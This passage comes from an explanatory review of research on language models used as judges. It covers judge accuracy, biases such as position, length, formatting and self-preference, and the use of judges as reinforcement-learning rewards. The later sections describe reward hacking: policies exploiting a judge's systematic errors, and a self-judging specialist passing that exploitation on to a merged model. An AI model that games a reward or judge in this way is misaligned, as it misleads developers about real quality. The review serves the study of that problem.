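Most judges had a sensitivity above 96 per cent, which means that they accepted nearly all the valid feedback. Their specificity, the share of invalid feedback that they rejected, was typically below 25 per cent. Here is what a judge with exactly those rates would do with 1,000 items:

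| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 925 valid items | 888 | 37 |
| 75 invalid items | 56 | 19 |

This judge is right on 907 items, or about 91 per cent, but a judge that accepted everything would be right on 92.5 per cent. Kappa is more informative here, at 0.24 for this judge and zero for the one that accepts everything. Two-thirds of this judge's rejections are mistakes, so a teacher who discarded the rejected items would lose more good feedback than bad.

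Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting 53.5 per cent of the invalid feedback but accepting only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback. Its accuracy on the same 1,000 items would be about 82 per cent, so a developer going by accuracy alone would discard the judge that rejected the most invalid feedback.

Adding judges helped only modestly. All 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid items, and a majority vote caught only 19.2 per cent. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9 per cent. Jain and colleagues also corrected the overall estimates statistically, because the judges' estimates of the share of valid feedback from one model ranged from 75.2 to 97.6 per cent, while the true figure was 92.8. The study covers one kind of task and mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may find more errors, but the same arithmetic applies to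 any task where bad responses are rare.

### Clinical answers in Rwanda

Medicine is harder to judge because experts often disagree. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, July 2026) compared five model judges with six Rwandan doctors on 524 questions from community health workers. Five language models and a local clinician had answered each question. Two doctors scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. A judge counted as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with 95 per cent probability.

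The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent to the doctors on 4 of the 11 criteria. A weighted combination of judges, fitted to the doctors' scores, was equivalent on 5. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on 8 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on 8. Most judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, although combining them reduced the difference.

On the same answers, the study found an average kappa of 0.90 between repeated runs of the same model, 0.53 between different models, 0.32 between doctors and 0.22 between models and doctors. This kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the values aren't comparable with those of Norman and colleagues. Each model was consistent across runs, and the models agreed with each other more than with the doctors, so agreement among several model judges is weak evidence that they are right.

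When scoring answers for demographic bias, nearly every judge gave every answer a perfect 5. The doctors disagreed about some of these answers, so it is hard to tell which ones the judges got wrong. Still, scores that are nearly always 5 can't help identify biased answers.

Length affected the scores here, unlike in the MT-bench tests. An increase of one standard unit in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for the doctors and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, although the judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore length. The doctors' odds of giving a higher score were also 2.65 times as high when a human had written the answer. Williams and colleagues treat this as a bias, but it could also be partly because the clinicians wrote better answers.

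Other medical studies found much closer agreement. Williams and colleagues cite OpenAI's HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria. It answered yes-or-no questions written for each case, such as whether the response gives the right dose. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1 per cent agreement (kappa 0.852) between the judge and physicians when they sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. Narrow questions seem to leave less room for a judge and a doctor to apply different standards. The Rwandan study also used a simple prompt without local clinical guidelines, so its results show what judges can do without much preparation.

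### When experts disagree

If two qualified people give different verdicts, a judge must contradict at least one of them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model could disagree with the doctors because it is closer to the truth, and that their study can't test this without an independent definition of a correct answer. In the MT-bench study, raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its judgment afterwards. They found it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 per cent. GPT-4's judgments may have contained something the raters had missed, or fluent arguments may simply have swayed them.

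Cao and colleagues looked for the source of such disagreements. Their judges chose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs and separately compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. That figure excludes two judges with severe position bias, and comparisons that changed when the order of the responses did. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated plan A more insightful. Seven human raters, judging 21 selected pairs, also agreed more often on the attributes (92.8 per cent) than on the better response (57.6 per cent).

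A judge that gives more weight to insight than to detail is mistaken only if the user asked for detail. But its priorities may not suit a particular use, and a developer can change them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved.

Many mismatches remain even with new priorities. Judges who preferred different responses agreed much less about facts than about most other attributes. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 66.0 per cent of comparisons and on factual accuracy in 64.2 per cent, but on harmfulness in 91.5 per cent. When two judges contradict each other about which answer is correct, at least one is wrong, whatever people prefer.

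Software repairs offer examples of both kinds of mismatch. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge accepted 22 patches that human raters had jointly rejected, though the raters had at first disagreed about 14 of them. The judge departed from the human consensus on 25 patches in all. On ten of these, it made a plain error by overlooking a requirement in its rubric. On nine others, the the dispute was over whether a patch may change code beyond the reported problem, a policy question that a rubric can settle in advance.

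## What irrelevant features change a verdict?

A judge is biased if a feature unrelated to quality, such as the order of two responses, consistently pushes its verdicts in one direction. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error. It is biased only if something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, made it more likely to accept the wrong answer. A test for bias therefore has to change the irrelevant feature while keeping the quality the same.

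### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues built such a test, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of responses with a known human preference. For style biases, a model rewrote both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A second model then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped any pair where its verdict differed from the original preference. Two human experts checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better response was still better in 97.

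Each judge compares the responses once before the change and once after. Its flip rate is the share of its originally correct verdicts that become wrong. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used a similar comparison but without human labels, so it couldn't distinguish verdicts that became wrong from those that became right. The table gives flip rates, in per cent, for seven of the 18 judges. The last column covers all 12 biases.

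| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | Cited authority | Confident tone | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Selene 1 Mini (8B, trained to judge) | 23.9 | 47.9 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 43.8 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
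| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 10.2 |

The bottom four models, all from 2025, changed their verdicts about a third as often as GPT-3.5. Cited authority and a confident tone had fairly little effect on them, but each of the first three biases still changed more than 20 per cent of verdicts for at least one of the four models.

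These rates include some flips caused by instability rather than bias. Claude had 384 verdicts that became wrong and 291 that became right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9 to 81.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 had 1,087 that became wrong and 118 that became right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1 to 47.6 per cent. So bias caused most of GPT-3.5's flips, but many of Claude's may have come from instability.

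### Position

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most of their judges favored the response shown first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in four open models from 2024. On average, swapping the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of pairs, ranging from 42.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8 per cent for Gemma 2.

Random inconsistency alone can't make a judge's verdicts conflict more than 50 per cent of the time when the two responses swap places. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p, independently in each order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 per cent. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q, they conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate matches a q of about 0.88.

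*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to two parts of the standard architecture. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model's reading of the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse. The usual method of encoding positions also gives distant text less weight. In the paper's experiments, the restriction to earlier tokens generally favored distant text, while the position encoding favored nearby text. Larger judges tended to prefer the first response and smaller ones the second.

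PINE makes the verdict provably independent of the order of the responses by letting them attend to each other and assigning positions by relevance. However, judging takes about twice as long and requires access to the model's internals. On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, Llama-3-70B scored 78.9 per cent with the responses in random order and 87.6 with PINE. But the ordinary judge scored 87.8 when the right response came first and 80.3 when it came second, so a random order should have given about 84. Measured against that average, PINE gained about 3.5 points with the 70-billion-parameter model and almost nothing with the 8-billion-parameter one.

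How much position bias recent judges show depends on the test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, for five judges including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test used pairs of identical responses. Zheng and colleagues had found that judges in 2023 already called identical responses a tie, even though most of them favored the first position when the responses differed. Swapping the order of two different responses is a harder test. Norman and colleagues found that the best judges of 2026 rarely reversed their verdicts after such a swap, but a small judge often did.

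Scalar reward models score one response at a time, but they can still favor an answer because of its position in a list. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in every reward model tested. Changing the models' internal representations reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels verdicts that depend only on position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Under this rule, Gemma would give a usable verdict on only about a fifth of pairs. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders keeps more information. If a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A is shown first and 0.3 when it is shown second, the average is 0.6 and A wins, whereas the two verdicts would produce a tie.

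### Length and formatting

Length is harder to test than position because a longer response often contains more information. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. In another 50 pairs, the two responses had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Each score below is the share of verdicts favoring the longer or markdown response minus the share favoring the other.

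| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the five judges favored padded responses, and Claude slightly favored the shorter response. When the shorter response was missing content, all five chose the full version at least 88 per cent of the time.

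The preference for markdown was stronger and more widespread. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. This sample is too small to settle how much formatting is worth, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these LLM judges overvalue it.

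Zhou and colleagues attribute both biases to preferences that models acquire in pretraining, though they didn't test this. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, introduced in 2024, corrects for length bias by estimating how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's. This corrects the leaderboard but leaves individual verdicts unchanged, so it doesn't help someone choosing between two responses.

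A change in spacing alone may affect a score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from RAND, an American research organization, that alters responses and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the average percentage of scores that matched the expected ones on student essays, graded from 1 to 6, and on two sets of yes-or-no safety judgments. The layout row averages three changes: blank lines, extra spaces and indentation.

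| Change to the response | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout only | 42.5 | 55.6 | 78.3 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer, same content | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout generally disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. That holds for the essays and HarmBench but not for FORTRESS. Judges also did worse on unaltered essays (top row) than on essays with a new layout, which weakens the conclusion. Layout clearly hurt performance only on HarmBench, by about 13 points, and each test used just ten responses. There is stronger evidence that scores on a six-point scale are unreliable even when the response is unchanged.

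### Confident tone and cited authority

JudgeBiasBench tests for authority bias by adding a citation to the worse response. In one example, a response cites a made-up work called "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" to support its claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. It tests the effect of a confident tone by adding a word such as "undoubtedly" to the wrong answer and removing such wording from the right one.

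These biases have shrunk a great deal in large general-purpose models, perhaps because such a model can check the claim itself. They still strongly affect some smaller judges. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model trained to judge, reversed 68.4 per cent of its correct verdicts when the worse response sounded more confident. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training a model to judge encourages it to rely on superficial cues. But Selene, another trained judge, has an overall flip rate close to that of Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size that was not trained to judge, so part of the difference between trained and general-purpose judges may be due to size.

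Large models are less resistant to a claim about other people's opinions. When the prompt stated that most people preferred the worse response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 19.5 per cent of its correct verdicts and Kimi K2 changed 22.6 per cent. Adding a statement of the writer's race to the better response changed 25.5 per cent of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 55.0 per cent of one scalar model's. Prejudice may not be the only reason the statement of race changed verdicts, since any irrelevant personal statement makes an answer slightly odd. A control with a neutral statement, such as the writer's favorite color, would help separate the two effects.

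### Does a judge prefer its own text?

Self-preference is a tendency to favor one's own responses beyond what their quality justifies. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether it existed. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it against human votes:

bias = P(judge picks its own response | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other response | people preferred the other)

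One measure of self-preference bias compares how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its own response and when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5 per cent of the time when people preferred its response and only 42.5 per cent when they preferred the other, which gives a bias of 0.52. But people preferred GPT-4's response in 88 per cent of these pairs. The remaining pairs were probably closer in quality, and so harder for any judge.

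Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a judge favors its own answers: it may recognize its own text, it may favor any text that it finds predictable, or its answers may really be better. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that a judge's preference for its own news summaries correlated with its ability to recognize them. The correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, and the study didn't compare the judges' verdicts with human ones.

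Wataoka and colleagues tested whether judges favor predictable text. They measured predictability by perplexity, the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token, which is lower for more predictable text. They grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity. Most of the open models favored the response with lower perplexity, often more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most of them favored their own text about as much as text from other models, which counts against the idea that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias toward its own text.

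Questions with known answers help show whether a judge prefers its own response because it is better or because of bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses such questions and reports that harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own response even though it is worse, is lower in larger judges and when judges write out their reasoning. For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses other models' verdicts as the standard and tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of responses and the data used in post-training.

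Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in these comparisons. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's own losing response with another model's losing response to the same question:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse response) − P(judge picks another model's worse response)

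If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40 per cent of the time and another model's wrong answers 36 per cent of the time, only the 4-point difference is self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, subtracting the second rate in this way removed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured bias, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

Even after correction, Gemma 2 9B favored its own worse responses by 22.9 points on AlpacaEval questions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the uncorrected figure fell from 49.8 per cent for the smallest model to 22.3 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, while the corrected figure rose from about zero to 11.9 points. Larger judges may therefore make fewer mistakes about their own responses but have more true self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that written reasoning helps.

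### Preference for the same model family

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour related models. Each judge scored responses from models of other sizes in its own family and from three other families, but never its own responses. The study compared different judges' scores for the same candidate, because a judge that scored its own family above the others might only be recognising better responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average score of 0.620, compared with 0.544 from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Lifts across the four families ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

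Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the judges' preference for responses from their own model family. A typical token had a probability of about 0.50 under a judge from the same family and 0.25 under a judge from another. Controlling for this difference in predictability reduced the preference by 61 per cent, though it remained significant. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because a shared style could make a text both more predictable and more appealing. To settle this, an experiment would have to change how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

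Together, these studies suggest that most of the self-preference reported in earlier tests came from real differences in quality and from uncertainty about difficult questions. A smaller bias remains, and familiarity explains it at least as well as self-recognition does.

A similar bias can enter through training data. Suppose a developer trains a small model on responses written by GPT-4o, then has GPT-4o judge its responses against a rival model's. The small model has learned to write like its judge, so it may win without being better. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in 2025. Unlike ordinary self-preference, it can affect a comparison in which the judge wrote neither response. Avoiding it requires knowing where each model's training data came from, which developers often don't disclose.

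### Rubrics, panels and counterexamples

Soumik compared several prompting remedies on 400 pairs from MT-bench. The most successful one combined a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging in both orders. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and statistically uncertain. A rubric alone produced no significant gains. Higher agreement doesn't show that a particular bias has shrunk. For example, judging in both orders produces more ties, and some will match ties in the human votes.

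A panel of judges can reduce biases that differ between its members, such as favoring responses from their own model family, but not biases they share, such as favoring markdown. When Awuni and colleagues used a panel in which one judge came from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5 per cent of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with one judge from each of the four families. A panel may also cost more without being more accurate. Dev and colleagues had judges check 32 edited records of agents' behavior, and their best panel of three was right 90.6 per cent of the time, as often as the best single judge.

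Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on counterexamples. They had GPT-4o write worse responses that contained subtle errors along with a tempting feature, such as a citation. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a small set of rationales and used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The flip rate fell from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent. The same training without counterexamples gave a rate of 20.7 per cent. However, accuracy on JudgeBench was lower with counterexamples, at 49.7 per cent compared with 53.4 per cent without them.

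The trained judge was also right more often on pairs with an added bias (77.4 per cent) than on the original pairs (72.1 per cent). This suggests it may have learned to treat some of the features as signs of a bad response. In the style tests, the tempting feature is always in the worse response, so a judge biased against that feature would do well. A fairer test would also add citations, formatting and confident wording to the better response.

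## What happens when a judge supplies the training reward?

When a judge's score is the reward for reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. By contrast, each mistake leads to only one wrong choice for the user when the judge just ranks finished responses.

### One training step

Suppose the request is for a letter declining a wedding invitation. The rubric gives 5 points for declining clearly, 2 for thanking the hosts, 2 for good wishes and 1 for keeping the letter short. The policy samples four letters, and the judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not (g = 0). A program then computes

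reward = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where w is the number of points for a criterion. GRPO then compares the rewards within the group to compute each letter's advantage.

| Letter | Criteria marked as met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines, thanks, good wishes | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| 2 | Declines, short | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Declines, short | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Thanks, short | 0.3 | −1.41 |

The update then changes the probability of every token in these letters. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, a study of story writing from Alibaba, give the quantity that GRPO maximizes, averaged over all tokens:

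min( ω × A, clip(ω, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the letter's advantage, and ω is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the letter. The clip function limits ω to a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, increasing the probability of a token in letter 1 brings no further benefit once that probability has risen by 20 per cent. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then samples new letters and the cycle repeats.

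All the tokens in a letter share one advantage, so the update also discourages the polite thanks in letter 4. Over thousands of requests these side effects mostly cancel out, but a consistent error by the judge does not. If the judge wrongly marks letter 4 as declining clearly, its reward rises to 0.8 and its advantage to +0.58. The advantages of letters 2 and 3 fall to −0.96, although nothing about them has changed. The update then pushes the policy towards a letter that never declines and away from two that do.

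### From preference labels to rubrics

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues kept the judge outside this cycle and used it only to label data for a scalar reward model. Pan and colleagues note that this kind of AI feedback greatly reduces labeling costs but introduces the judge's biases. Revision is also slow, because changing a principle requires new labels and a new reward model.

OpenAI moved the judge into the cycle with *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers broke the desired behavior into short statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it sounds judgmental. A prompted judge estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a small linear model combined the estimates:

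total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢ × p(statement i is true)

The helpfulness score still came from a scalar model, but a developer who wanted fewer lectures in refusals could now edit a statement or refit the weights without collecting new human comparisons.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced later in 2024, gives the written safety policy to both the model being trained and the judge. The model is first fine-tuned to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. During reinforcement learning, a judge with the same rules in its prompt scores the answers. OpenAI says its o3 and o4-mini models can reason about its safety policies in this way when they respond to potentially unsafe prompts.

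Those rules were general, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each request its own rubric, as in the letter example, and applies the method to medicine and science. The judge can mark each criterion separately, or read the whole rubric and give one score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) lists successful uses of rubric rewards in both fields, as well as in general instruction following and software agents. Judges probably handle narrow questions better than requests for an overall score, as the medical comparisons of judges and doctors suggested. However, a quality missing from the rubric adds nothing to the reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to preserve it.

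In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare its own responses in pairs, guided by a mixture of general rubrics and ones that people had written for particular kinds of request. Moonshot kept training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment on those tasks would carry over to essays and conversation.

### A reference answer and ties

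A judge can anchor its score to a reference answer instead of a rubric. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee's report on its model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, describes a judge that decides whether each response is better than, about equal to or worse than a reference answer. A response earns a reward of 1 if it is better or about equal, and 0 if it is worse.

Shopee wanted to stop small scoring errors from reversing the direction of an update. Suppose four responses are equally good, but a scalar model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the second and third responses get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. The best and worst letters in the earlier example got the same advantages, though their rewards differed by 0.6. A judge that rates all four responses equal to the reference gives them the same reward, so the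 differences between them don't affect the update.

Shopee trained the 8-billion-parameter judge using RM-R1's method, with 19,000 added examples from online retail and 6,000 pairs labeled as ties, and froze it before training the policy. On the company's own test, the judge was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent for the scalar model it replaced. On ties alone, the figures were 98.8 and 51.2 per cent. A scalar model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so part of the gap on ties probably comes from the output format. The paper also reports 84.3 per cent agreement with GPT-4's verdicts, compared with 74.1 per cent for a scalar model. It gives the lead as 9.4 points, though the difference is 10.2.

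A judge that calls an equal response worse still reverses an update, so the paper's claim that the three verdicts "fundamentally" prevent reversed updates is too strong. The scheme also offers no reward for exceeding the reference, so the reference's quality limits what the policy can learn. Groups in which every response gets the same verdict waste computation. Shopee sampled more responses per request, which cut the rate of such groups by 17 per cent. It also added penalties for length and repetition, but about 5 per cent of groups still had identical rewards.

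The finished model averaged 85.79 on Shopee's retail benchmark, up from 85.14 for the earlier CompassMax-V3. Shopee also changed the fine-tuning data and merged two models, so this small gain is weak evidence about the judge's effect.

### A judge for stories

Stories have no reference answer, so Li and colleagues picked one of the policy's own stories at random from each group and had the judge compare every other story with it. A story earned +1 if it was better and −1 if it was worse. In a group of eight, this takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but it makes the reward noisier. With a perfect judge, the fourth-best story beats four of the others and loses to three, so its average reward is 1/7, but on any single draw it gets +1 or −1.

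The researchers trained the judge on more than 4,000 pairs labeled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rationales for these pairs, and the researchers kept the roughly 1,400 whose verdicts matched the screenwriter's and stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. They first trained the judge to imitate these rationales, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on machine-labeled pairs where several models agreed. On 500 new pairs, the judge matched the screenwriters 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1 for a scalar model.

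They then trained a 72-billion-parameter story model with this judge and had people compare its stories with other models' on 300 new prompts. People preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1 per cent of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4 per cent, with the rest tied. The most informative comparison was with a story model trained in the same way except that its rewards came from the scalar model. The model trained with the generative judge won 62.7 per cent of those comparisons.

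This is a larger benefit than the generative models in *SHE* and *RRC* gave as rewards. The most likely reason is that the scalar model did little better than chance on these stories. The result is still good evidence that a judge can be useful as a reward while disagreeing with experts on nearly a third of pairs, and it rests on the judgments of human readers rather than another model.

### A policy that judges itself

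*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) takes this furthest by using the model being trained as its own judge. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for fields such as mathematics, coding and software agents, each by fine-tuning and then GRPO. Rules or test cases supply the reward where a program can check the work. For everything else, DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models, and the specialist scores its own responses against a rubric. Reinforcement learning trains the same network both to write responses and to judge them.

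Finally, DeepSeek merges more than ten specialists into one model. The merged model writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This stage uses no judge, but if a specialist has learned to exploit its own judge, the merged model will copy that behaviour along with the specialist's skills.

The advantage of self-judging is that the judge shares the policy's weights, so it improves with the policy and trains on its current output. A frozen judge scores responses that become less like its training data as the policy changes. DeepSeek says the method produces "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The paper gives no measurements to support either claim, and its benchmark results can't separate the judge's effect from the effects of a new architecture and more than 32 trillion tokens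 of pretraining.

A model that serves as both policy and judge risks having the same blind spots in both roles, as the results of Lu and colleagues on self-checking suggest. If it can't detect a fault in an argument as the policy, it probably can't detect it as the judge either, and will reward itself for the fault. Only the human annotations are independent of the model, so they have to cover the kinds of error that matter. The recovery that He and colleagues saw in a model trained on its own verdicts is somewhat encouraging, but the number puzzles in that study were easy to check.

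### Why optimization finds the errors

A policy overoptimizes when the judge's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias, for example through longer responses, instead of the quality.

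Noise in a judge's scores does limited harm by itself. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a best-of-N winner's score advantage over the average response comes from noise. The winner's quality still rises as N grows, but more slowly than its score. Quality falls only if some responses score highly because of a feature associated with low quality.

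In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 responses have a quality spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the judge scores them perfectly. The remaining one is worthless, but a flaw in the judge gives it a 10. A user who keeps the highest-scoring response will end up with a worthless one whenever the candidates include even one.

| Responses sampled | Chance that a worthless one wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
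|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.6 | 3.3 |

The score rises throughout the table, while quality rises and then collapses. Yet this judge ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly, so it would look almost perfect on a benchmark of such pairs. *Chasing the Tail* argues that, in general, performance depends on how accurate the reward is among the best responses, while earlier analyses related it to average error over all responses. Early in training, it is enough for the judge to reliably tell bad responses from decent ones. Once all the policy's responses are at least decent, the judge has to tell good ones from excellent ones, and its errors there determine what the policy learns next.

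Reinforcement learning reaches the flaw faster than sampling does because it changes how common each kind of response is. If each round of training doubled the odds of the worthless response, its share of the output would rise from one in 1,000 to about half in ten rounds.

Pan and colleagues add that the judge's errors can change during training. A reward model learns from a finite set of responses, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, the reward model has to score texts less like those it was trained on. Its errors therefore tend to grow just as training begins to select for them.

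### The curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human judgments, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled the data for smaller "proxy" models. They then optimized against a proxy and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, the gold score followed two simple curves:

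best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the initial rate of gain and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more gain before the decline. The proxies were scalar models, so the results left open whether judges that reason or follow rubrics would behave differently.

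Proxy and gold scores seem not to keep rising together as training continues. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy with rubric rewards on medical requests and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of health questions from another source. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score reached 31.2 per cent. By step 600 the proxy score had climbed to 72 per cent and the gap between the two had widened from 29 to 44 points, so the gold score must have fallen to about 28 per cent. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5 per cent and then fell 22 points within the 600 steps.

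The medical decline is small and the scientific one is severe, but the training reward would have revealed neither, since it averaged 98.0 per cent on the medical requests and 94.8 per cent on the scientific ones between steps 400 and 600. The paper finds the worst damage on questions unlike those in training. That makes sense if the policy has learned how this judge applies these rubrics, because that knowledge is of little use elsewhere.

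*MetaRubric* (2026) reports that some judges gave high marks on a criterion to responses that contained none of the required content. To address this, its reward includes whether the response covers and supports the required content, and its rubric adapts to the policy's responses during training. A panel of three stronger judges then scores the results on separate questions. Tying the reward to content should make empty responses less rewarding, although a model still has to decide whether the content is there.

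### Testing the defenses

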